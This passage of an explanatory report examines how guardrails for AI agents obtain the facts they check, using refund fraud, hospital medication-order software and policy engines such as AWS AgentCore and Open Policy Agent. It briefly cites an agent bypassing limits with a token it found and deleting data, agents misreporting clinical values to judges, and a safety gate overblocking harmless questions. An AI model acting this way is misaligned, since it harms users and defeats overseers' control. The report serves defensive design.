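To connect accounts A, B and C, the shop has to record the devices and cards used by all its customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. These records can reveal that two people live together or that one pays the other's bills. They also produce false links, because flatmates may share a tablet and a second-hand phone may still be tied to its previous owner's refunds.

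Fraudsters can break some of the links. Dataconomy reports that organised groups rotate their internet addresses while sending false claims. Shopping agents may also break links when the customer is honest. Egemen Ertop, who runs fraud prevention at the games marketplace Kinguin, said at the webinar that a shop may lose location and device data if the customer never visits its site.

A task number passed from company to company with a purchase could replace some of this information, but Luitel warns that even a random number can connect a person's activity across services. He wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved. These limits protect privacy, but a number that expires with the task can't be used to calculate a 30-day total.

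The shop can at least limit who receives the customer's purchase history. AP2 requires agents to disclose only the conditions that a verifier needs, and a refund service could follow the same principle. It would keep the purchases, cards and device links to itself and tell the guardrail only that this refund would bring the linked total to $520, above the $500 limit. A guardrail built on an outside company's language model would then never receive the history.

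## Medication orders checked against the patient record

For decades, hospitals have had software that compares a doctor's electronic drug order with the patient's record and can warn the doctor or refuse the order. Similar checks for AI agents, such as adding up a customer's refunds across several chats, are a fairly new idea. The hospital software's past performance is some guide to how well a guardrail with access to the records might work.

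### One prescription, four patients

Bactrim is a common antibiotic. The usual adult dose for traveller's diarrhoea is one double-strength tablet every 12 hours for five days, according to the label text in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Bactrim Ds*. An order for that dose looks correct for any adult, but four facts about the patient could make it dangerous.

| Fact about the patient | Part of the record | What should happen |
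|---|---|---|
| Allergy to sulfonamides, the drug family that Bactrim belongs to | Allergy list | Choose another drug |
| Severe kidney impairment | Laboratory results | Adjust the dose and monitor, or choose another drug |
| Takes dofetilide, a heart-rhythm drug | Medication list | Choose another drug |
| Takes warfarin, a blood thinner | Medication list | Monitor closely, or choose another drug |

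The Bactrim label, which Medthority reproduces, rules out the drug for patients who have the allergy or take dofetilide. It also rules out the drug for patients with severe kidney impairment if nobody can monitor their kidney function. The protocol of *ASEPTIC*, a trial of the same drug in people with liver disease, shows how a laboratory result can change the dose. Patients take one dose a day, but they switch to every other day if their kidney filtration rate falls below 30 millilitres a minute and stop if it falls below 15.

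Warfarin doesn't fit a simple choice between allowing and blocking. Bactrim can strengthen its effect and cause bleeding, but a doctor can manage this by testing the patient's blood more often or lowering the warfarin dose. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) therefore recommends an alert for this pair but not a "hard stop", which the prescriber can't override. (Leapfrog is a US nonprofit that grades hospitals on safety, and CPOE stands for computerised physician order entry.)

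### How many dangerous orders the software detects

In 2025, 90 percent of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard for order-checking software, up from 66 percent in 2018, according to Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). To meet the standard, the software must warn about at least 60 percent of common, serious prescribing errors in a test, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), so a hospital can pass even if its software misses up to 40 percent of them.

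Average scores on the test have recently been about 75 percent, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). Even among 16 hospitals that all used the same record system and drug database, scores ranged from 26 to 89 percent in 2024.

The most detailed results are older and come from *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020), which analysed tests from 2,314 US hospitals between 2009 and 2018. Each hospital entered invented patients into its live system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then ordered drugs that would be dangerous for those patients and recorded whether the software gave a warning. Most of these orders came from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also included harmless orders, so a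 hospital couldn't score well if its software warned about every order.

| Dangerous orders detected | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and drug interactions | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and diagnoses | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Allergies only | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Diagnoses only | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Hospitals chose whether to take part, so the national average was probably lower.

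The software could read the invented patients' records, so missing data can't explain these failures. Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, with every alert switched on, and it detected 94 percent of the dangerous orders. The 358 hospitals that used it averaged between 61 and 69 percent from 2017 to 2019 because they had configured it differently.

The largest gap was in detecting orders for drugs that are risky for older people. Medi-Span detected all of these orders, but the hospitals detected an average of 22 percent in 2018. This check needs only the patient's age, which every hospital has, so the hospitals had apparently switched the rule off or set it up badly.

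Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span. The 94 percent figure also leaves out how many unnecessary alerts the full product would produce, and hospitals have a reason to switch some of those alerts off.

Even imperfect software may prevent a lot of harm. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies of hospitals and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with computer ordering as with paper. Most of the studies compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Some of the reduction may also come from eliminating illegible handwriting rather than from checking orders against the record. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction checks on patients as unproven.

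### When the record is wrong

The simulated tests also leave out the outdated records that real hospitals have to work with. Staff enter each invented patient's details just before the test, so the record is complete and current. A real patient's record can be years out of date, even though doctors and courts treat it as the main account of her condition and treatment.

Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in their records. Drug databases contain rules about medicines that can harm a fetus, but those rules can't produce an alert if the record doesn't show that the patient is pregnant.

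The software can also miss conflicts with drugs prescribed elsewhere. Suppose a patient gets her warfarin from a clinic that doesn't share records with the hospital. The software checks an order for Bactrim against the hospital's medication list, finds no conflict and allows it. Failing closed, or blocking orders when data is missing, wouldn't help because nothing appears to be missing. A program can recognise an empty flight status field in an airline reservation, but a medication list without warfarin looks the same whether the patient doesn't take it or nobody recorded it.

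A patient may be the only person present who knows that she takes a blood thinner. If the hospital's database doesn't list the drug and she mentions it to an AI agent, a guardrail that reads only the database will miss it. She usually has no reason to lie about taking it, unlike a customer who wants a refund. A guardrail could therefore accept her statement as grounds for more caution, though it shouldn't accept an unsupported claim that an allergy on her record is wrong.

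Some allergies in patient records are wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examined alerts about drugs that patients may tolerate. Nausea was the recorded reaction in 16.3 percent of the alerts that clinicians overrode. Opioids caused more than half of the alerts, and nausea is a common side effect of opioids. It doesn't usually indicate an allergy, but the software treats it as one once somebody has put it on the allergy list.

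### Why clinicians override alerts

In the same study, clinicians overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5 percent of those where the recorded reaction was life-threatening. The software produced an average of 11 alerts for each patient who had any.

Alerts about drug interactions do only slightly better. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large hospital overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 alerts in the most severe category. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports an override rate of 92.2 percent at a Saudi hospital.

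A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. At the Saudi hospital, doctors most often said they would monitor the patient as recommended (33 percent) or, second most often, adjust the dose (27.1 percent). Both are sensible responses to a warning about warfarin with Bactrim. However, a doctor in a hurry can also select one of these reasons just to close the alert.

Studies disagree about how many overrides are appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies and found that the share ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Many alerts are therefore useless, but clinicians who routinely override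 them also override some that matter.

Some false alarms occur because the software uses too little of the record. The hospital with 38,409 severe alerts found that its software did not use patient-specific values, such as a heart measurement that shows whether a drug combination is affecting the patient's heart rhythm, and that it compared drugs over too long a period. Using more of the record could reduce both alerts and missed dangers.

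### Agents that work in patient records

Language-model agents can read these records and place orders in them. *MedAgentBench* (2025) tests this with 300 tasks written by clinicians, in a simulated hospital system with 100 patients and more than 700,000 records. An agent might have to look up a patient's potassium level and order a replacement dose if it is low. The paper tested 12 models and concluded that they weren't yet reliable enough, but newer models have since replaced all of them.

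A later benchmark, *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025), has 2,931 questions that require an agent to find information in patient records but not change them. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses longer tasks based on real consultations, in which an agent must investigate, decide, place orders and write notes. The benchmark then checks the orders against the resulting state of the record.

An agent with full access to the record can still misread it. *GRASP* (2026) describes a task in which every patient with a current opioid prescription should also have naloxone, which reverses an overdose. Agents sometimes identified the drug correctly but ignored the order's status, so they counted opioid orders that had finished or that staff had marked as entered by mistake.

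A danger can also depend on two entries in different places. In one *SEAM* (2026) task, a retirement home resident takes warfarin daily, and the medication round assigns him a cup of aspirin, which adds to the risk of bleeding. The agent has to connect his prescription with the contents of the cup to recognise the danger.

The tools that supply the record can fail too. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults into these tools and tested nine model configurations on tasks that each could normally complete. The agents failed in 32.2 to 67.8 percent of attempts with these faults. MedGuard, which verifies what an agent reads and determines whether an uncertain write went through, raised the rate of safe success by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. A guardrail that reads the record through the same faulty tools would need similar protection.

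Deciding what to do about a problem in the record is also difficult. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a language model on patients of Britain's National Health Service. According to the summary in *MDIA* (2026), the model detected every case with a clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9 percent, mainly because it applied guidelines without considering the patient's circumstances.

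### The same check with and without the record

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares safety checks that had different amounts of information. Ghafouri took 193 correct solutions to MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies separately.

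Ghafouri measured how well a judge told faulty copies from correct originals by subtracting the share of originals it flagged from the share of copies it flagged. A judge that flags everything scores zero, which is equivalent to the coin flip in the refund example.

The table shows the average results when the judges had instructions to examine each step.

| What the judge received | Score when the fault left the agent's final answer unchanged | Score when it changed the answer | Correct solutions flagged |
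|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Tool calls added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Responses from the patient record added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Access to the patient record greatly reduced false alarms. Without the laboratory result, judges couldn't confirm that a potassium order was necessary, and many flagged correct orders. The record helped most with faults where the agent misreported a clinical value, because judges could compare the agent's number with the recorded one.

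Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at detecting those misreported values. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents also did better without the agent's own account of its work.

Access to the record didn't guarantee the right decision. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses even with all the information. In a sample of 40 cases that judges had called safe, the judges acknowledged in nine explanations that the agent's number contradicted the record.

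Ghafouri also tested a rule-based program with access to the full record. The program detected 71 percent of the faults, a majority vote of the judges detected 87 percent, and the two together detected 97 percent. The judges caught all 60 orders with the wrong clinical code, and the program missed all of them, but the program detected 70 percent of misreported values, compared with 35 percent for the judges. Ghafouri had used the same program to select the correct solutions, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. Its false-alarm rate on other correct work is unknown, so the 97 percent should be treated with some caution.

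The experiment doesn't settle the Bactrim case, because none of the faults involved an allergy or a drug interaction. The judges also received only the records the agent had looked up, and they reviewed finished work instead of stopping orders. Still, the experiment directly compares the same check with and without record contents, and the difference is large.

Hospitals might still find the judges' warnings annoying. Ghafouri calculates that only 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be correct if one action in a hundred were faulty. Doctors who already dismiss most alerts would probably learn to dismiss these too.

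### When refusing harms the patient

A guardrail that blocks an agent's order is a hard stop, so nobody can override it out of habit. Penn Medicine describes a 2006–2007 trial that tested a nearly hard stop on orders combining warfarin with Bactrim's active ingredients. Clinicians dropped the order in 57.2 percent of cases after the nearly hard stop, compared with 13.5 percent in the control group.

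The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed. None came to harm, but the delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial produced only 342 alerts, so four delays were not negligible.

Leapfrog recommends hard stops only for the few orders that are never worth the risk, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid. Co and colleagues report that some hospitals have removed this option from the ordering system, so doctors can't choose it and no alert is needed. A developer could do the same with an agent's ordering tool. Removing Bactrim wouldn't work, because most patients can take it safely.

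When a record is missing, the right choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do, as with Instagram account recovery. In the refund example, waiting usually does little harm, because an honest customer gets her money a few days late. In medicine, the harm depends on the illness. Someone with mild traveller's diarrhoea can wait for a kidney test before taking Bactrim. But the US Food and Drug Administration has also approved Bactrim for Pneumocystis pneumonia, which can kill people with weak immune systems. A guardrail that treats the two missing kidney tests alike will either make the pneumonia patient wait too long or expose the diarrhoea patient to an unnecessary risk.

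*PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores health agents that talk to patients. An agent earns a higher score for checking the patient's medications and allergies before giving advice, but loses no points for skipping this check when it sends the patient to hospital in a clear emergency.

Applying a check too broadly can also block harmless help. *MDIA* describes a gate that compares drugs with the patient's condition when the system writes documents such as patient leaflets. Extending the gate to every kind of task lowered the system's overall score by 13.8 percentage points in a test on 50 samples, because the system refused to answer educational questions that only mentioned a drug.

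A guardrail for medication orders needs an option between allowing and blocking, such as asking a doctor or pharmacist to decide within a time limit that depends on the illness. If a kidney test result is pending, the doctor might authorise the first dose of Bactrim and hold the rest, because poor kidney function mainly causes harm by letting the drug build up over several doses. If the record doesn't show whether the patient is allergic to the drug, someone should ask her before she takes the first tablet, because even one could cause a severe reaction.

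## Policy engines and where they get their facts

Companies that deploy AI agents often put their rules in a policy engine, a separate program that receives a proposed action and returns "allow" or "deny". Unlike a hospital's ordering software, which has the patient's record when it applies a rule, the engine may have no connection to the orders and accounts its rules mention, so somebody has to supply those facts.

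### Enforcing, deciding and fetching

Access-control designers divided up this work long before there were AI agents. The standards body OASIS already drew the division in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)* (2002), a standard for writing access rules. The current definitions are in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017):

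- The policy enforcement point asks for a decision and carries it out.
- The policy decision point applies the rules.
- The policy information point supplies facts about the user, the object and the circumstances.

In the refund example, the enforcement point holds back the `issue_refund` call for order 4471. The context handler, a go-between, queries the information point for any earlier refund of the order and adds the result to the request. The decision point then applies the shop's rule, and the enforcement point runs or drops the call.

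The decision point never queries the payments database itself. Unless someone has connected an information point to that database, the shop can pay the same refund twice even if its rules are correct and its engine works properly.

Besides "Permit" and "Deny", an XACML engine can return "NotApplicable" when no rule covers the request, or "Indeterminate" when it can't reach a decision. The standard describes both deny-biased and permit-biased enforcement points, so a company has to choose which kind it wants.

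### What an AgentCore rule can read

AWS released its policy engine for agents on 3 March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls, the engine decides whether to allow them, and the gateway enforces the decisions (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Neither the gateway nor the engine looks up account records.

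Developers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. As in LEANGUARD, a call goes through only if a "permit" rule allows it and no "forbid" rule blocks it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that allows a refund only if the user is John and the amount is below $500. (AWS describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the sample rule would stop John from refunding exactly $500.) The table shows what such a rule can read.

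| Fact | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the caller | John, with his role | The login system, in a signed token |
| Name of the tool | `process_refund` | The agent's call |
| Gateway | The refund gateway | AWS |
| Arguments of the call | Order 12345, $450 | The agent |
| Current time | 2:58 | AWS |

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only context a rule can read is the call's arguments, although another AWS page also mentions the clock. Developers also can't define new kinds of object, such as an order with an owner and a refund history. The rule therefore has no information about the order except its number, unless somebody adds more to the call.

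### One refund rule with two sources

Suppose the shop never refunds more than the customer paid for an order:

```
allow issue_refund(order, amount)
    when already_refunded + amount <= amount_paid
```

The customer paid $120 for order 4471, and another copy of the agent refunded all of it yesterday. Because Cedar can't query the payments ledger, a developer might add `already_refunded` to the tool's arguments and let the agent fill it in.

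| Who supplies `already_refunded` | Value | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | $0 | 0 + 120 ≤ 120 | Allow, wrongly |
| The payments ledger | $120 | 120 + 120 ≤ 120 | Block |

This can go wrong even when the agent is honest. Yesterday's refund happened in another chat, so $0 is a reasonable guess. The engine evaluates the rule correctly both times, and an auditor who reviewed only the rule would find no fault in it.

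To use the ledger's number, the developer can write an interceptor, a function that the gateway runs before the policy engine. AWS's *Types of interceptors* confirms that it can rewrite the call or answer it directly. For the refund, it would do this:

```
before the policy engine runs:
    call.already_refunded = ledger.total_refunded(call.order)
    call.amount_paid = orders.amount_paid(call.order)
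    if either look-up fails, refuse the call
```

The interceptor function has to overwrite any value the agent gives for `already_refunded`. Cedar rules can read only the arguments listed in the tool's description, so the developer presumably has to list `already_refunded` there, where the agent can fill it in too. If somebody later removed the interceptor, the rule could keep using the agent's number without an error message.

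*Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), an AWS post reproduced by HKU SPACE AI Hub, demonstrates the same technique with insurance claims. Users in the European Union may read summaries but not individual claims. Cedar can't look up where a user is, so an interceptor adds the location to the call.

The sample code assigns the location "UNKNOWN" to any user who isn't on its list. AWS's rules permit every call and then forbid certain ones for EU users, so an EU user missing from the list could probably read individual claims. It would be safer to permit those reads only for users with a known location outside the EU.

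### Rules that remember a session

Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened in between (InfoQ, 2026). AWS has since built Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about earlier events.

In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance look-up returned within the past hour. This stops the agent from sending money to an account number it made up. Another rule blocks any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more, so it allows two transfers of 1,000 but blocks a third.

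The engine records these events itself, so the agent can't get it to accept an approval that never happened. But according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the history covers only one session, and a rule can look back at most 24 hours. The caller also chooses the session ID and can start an empty history by sending a new ID. AWS warns that a session limit won't stop a determined caller.

The seven refunds in seven chats would therefore pass if each chat had its own session, and even a shared session couldn't enforce a 30-day limit. Changing one of these rules also ends the open sessions, so their running totals restart at zero.

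### Four routes for a deciding fact

A fact can reach the check in four ways, and each has a different cost.

| | The agent states it | The transcript holds an earlier reading | The check fetches it | The system of record enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could falsify it | The agent, or anyone who misleads it | Someone who tampers with the tool or its result | Someone who can change the record or the look-up | Someone who can change the record or the rule |
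| Delay | No added wait, but the fact's age is unknown | No added wait, but the fact may be hours old | A network call, for a nearly current fact | Very little, for a current fact |
| Cost to build | Almost none | Low | Code and credentials for each database | Changes to core software |
| Who receives private data | The agent | The agent and the guardrail | The check | Nobody new |
| If the source is down | The call goes ahead | The call goes ahead on the old reading | The check has no answer | The change can't happen either |

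A policy engine can rely on an agent's statement for facts that the agent itself determines, such as the amount it wants to refund. For any other fact, relying on the agent's statement takes the least work mainly because nobody has checked the fact.

The same trade-off between a record's age and the work of refreshing it applies when a policy engine stores its own copy. Open Policy Agent is a widely used policy engine, and its documentation page *External Data* compares several ways to do this. A login token can list a user's groups, but the list doesn't change until the user logs in again. A central server can supply whole datasets at regular intervals. If the server updates its copy every five minutes and the engine collects it every two, the engine's data can be seven minutes out of date.

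A seven-minute delay hardly matters for a list of the countries a shop delivers to, but it matters a great deal for a refund ledger because a fraudster can finish two chats in that time. Open Policy Agent can also receive each change as it happens, which shortens the delay, but the whole dataset still has to fit in the engine's memory.

Fetching a fact during the decision avoids relying on an outdated copy. AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* notes that this adds network delay and depends on reaching the source. AWS's post on interceptors puts Cedar's evaluation time at under a millisecond, but an interceptor also takes time to start and run.

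A fact can become outdated after it is fetched but before the refund runs, as in the examples of the withdrawn permissions and the simultaneous chats. None of the four routes helps if the record itself is wrong, such as a medication list that omits the patient's warfarin.

### Who else gets to read the record

To state a customer's refund total, an agent must first read her refund history, so the company that runs the model receives that history too. A tool result in the transcript usually contains more than the fact needed for the decision. A call to `get_order` might return her address, phone number and the items she bought, and a guardrail built on another company's model would receive all of it.

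A check that fetches the fact can retrieve less data, like the guardrail that received only a linked refund total. The developer still has to protect the check's credentials, because anyone who stole them could also query the ledger.

Logs can also expose private data. AWS's post on interceptors says the audit log can record every decision "with full context", which is useful after an incident. But the interceptor in the same post adds the user's identity and temporary access credentials to the tool's arguments. If the log stores those arguments, anyone who can read it could use the credentials until they expire.

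#### A boundary that filters what the agent reads

A company can also filter the replies its systems send to an agent, so that the agent never receives data it doesn't need. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested software that sits between the agent and the company's systems. It can block an outgoing call, hold it for an outside decision or narrow it, for example by limiting a search to one project. It then removes forbidden records and fields from the reply.

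Whoever is responsible for the data decides the limits on what any agent may do. An agent's developer can tighten those limits but can't loosen them. The agent never holds the password to the underlying system, so it can't bypass the limits the way the PocketOS agent did, by using a token it had found.

The experiment consisted of 3,621 trials in imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which are used for tracking tasks and support requests. Agents built on four models worked either with their prompts as the only restraint or with both their prompts and the boundary. Some tasks included an attacker who adapted to the agent's replies.

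A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the agent, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6 percent without the boundary to 0.2 percent with it. When Millstone and colleagues gave each group of related tasks equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9.

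These figures somewhat overstate the boundary's benefit. An agent without the boundary failed as soon as it read a protected field, even if it did nothing with the information, and the boundary is designed to remove such fields.

The share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent because some requests needed data or actions that the boundary blocked. But the share they completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points when one language model judged the answers, and by 19.1 when another did.

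Some information still leaked. In four trials, the agent's answer contained an exact protected value that it had never received, so it must have inferred the value from other information. In another trial, an agent drew conclusions from the number of rows left after filtering.

Millstone and colleagues work at Redpanda Data, which uses a fuller version of the software in production. They didn't test spending totals, rules about the order of events or lasting human approvals, so their results have little bearing on the seven refunds. In the main comparison, the boundary beat a prompt, but they didn't compare it with a guardrail that reviewed the agent's output, such as a second model reading the transcript.

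The boundary reports to the agent only that a call failed, because giving a reason could reveal what the policy protects. The drawback is that agents in the ActPlane tests complied far more often when they received an explanation. A refund service could probably safely say "this order has already been refunded" to the customer who placed the order, but not to a stranger who typed in her order number.

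### When the source is down

Suppose the refund rule needs the order, payments and account databases, and each is available 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available at the same time 99.7 percent of the time. The check would then lack at least one fact for about 26 hours a year, compared with about 9 hours if it needed only one database.

A company has to decide in advance what happens to refunds when the ledger is unavailable. Open Policy Agent's built-in functions for fetching data don't retry a failed request, and its documentation leaves the company's own software to handle a missing decision. If that software approves refunds when it receives no decision, every refund passes during an outage. A fraudster who could overload the ledger could then disable the check.

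Failing closed prevents this but makes honest customers wait. The shop could spare some of them the wait by still paying claims below $20 during an outage, up to a total of $1,000, and queuing the rest. This limits the loss to $1,000 per outage, but only if the running total is stored somewhere that hasn't failed too.

When the ledger comes back, the shop should check the waiting refunds against the ledger's current state. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading order queued after approval. If the agent's trading limit falls while the order waits, the system rejects the old approval when the order is about to go out.

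### Checking the log afterwards

A company could avoid both delays and outages by letting every call through and reviewing the log later. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, argues that this can't replace deciding beforehand whether to allow each call, because a log records an action's effects but can't prevent them.

Faramesh is software that works on this principle. It runs a tool only with a signed approval for that exact action, and if it can't reach a decision, it refuses the action or puts it on hold. It refused or held the action in all 200 test cases with a timeout or an emergency stop. Half of its decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds, and 95 percent took less than 9.61 milliseconds. Fatmi measured these times on a single computer, so they don't include a look-up in a remote database.

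Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, calls the boundary non-bypassable, and none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. However, he measured coverage at 99.93 percent in normal operation, which by his definition means about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without a valid approval. He attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced. Even if he is right, a non-bypassable boundary should have stopped those attempts too.

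His argument about logs is convincing for actions that nobody can undo. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and no reviewer could have read a log entry in time to stop it. The argument is weaker for reversible actions, such as edits to a project file, which developers can review and undo later.

Logs and advance decisions also depend on each other. A payments ledger is a log of past refunds, and the rule against a second refund can't work without it. AWS recommends running new rules in log-only mode at first to check whether they behave as expected. Calls that the new rules would block still go through during this trial, so it should be short for tools that move money.

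### Leaving the rule to the system of record

The shop could build the refund rule into the payments ledger instead of sending facts to a policy engine. The ledger would add up the earlier refunds and record the new one in a single transaction, so two simultaneous chats couldn't both succeed. The shop wouldn't have to copy the customer's history anywhere. If the ledger went down, the shop couldn't pay any refunds, so none would go unchecked.

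In the ledger, the rule would also block any second refund, whether it came from another agent, a member of staff or a forgotten script. A gateway checks only the calls that pass through it. AWS's insurance example uses the same approach for reading data. The database returns only the rows that the user may read, even if the agent's query asks for every claim.

This is the strongest of the four routes for duplicate refunds and similar rules about records, but it has practical disadvantages. AWS points out that a new "forbid" rule in its engine takes effect immediately, while a change to a company's core payment software can take much longer, and a shop that rents its software may not be able to change it at all. The ledger may also lack some facts, such as the fraud team's freeze, which is in the account database.

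The ledger's check can also fail, as Meta's comparison of email addresses did. A policy engine in front of the ledger can repeat the most important checks, provided it gets its facts from the records rather than from the agent.

The ledger's main limitation is that it can't read the conversation. In the airline example, the booking system has no basis for rejecting a $95 charge to a customer who agreed to pay $80.

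The airline can fix this by adding a confirmation button that stores the flight and the $80 in the booking system, which could then block a $95 charge. LEANGUARD ties its confirmations to the exact action for the same reason. This works well when the airline only needs the customer to agree to a price or make a choice, but badly when it needs to know whether a claim is true, because she can press a button marked "illness" as easily as she can type the word.
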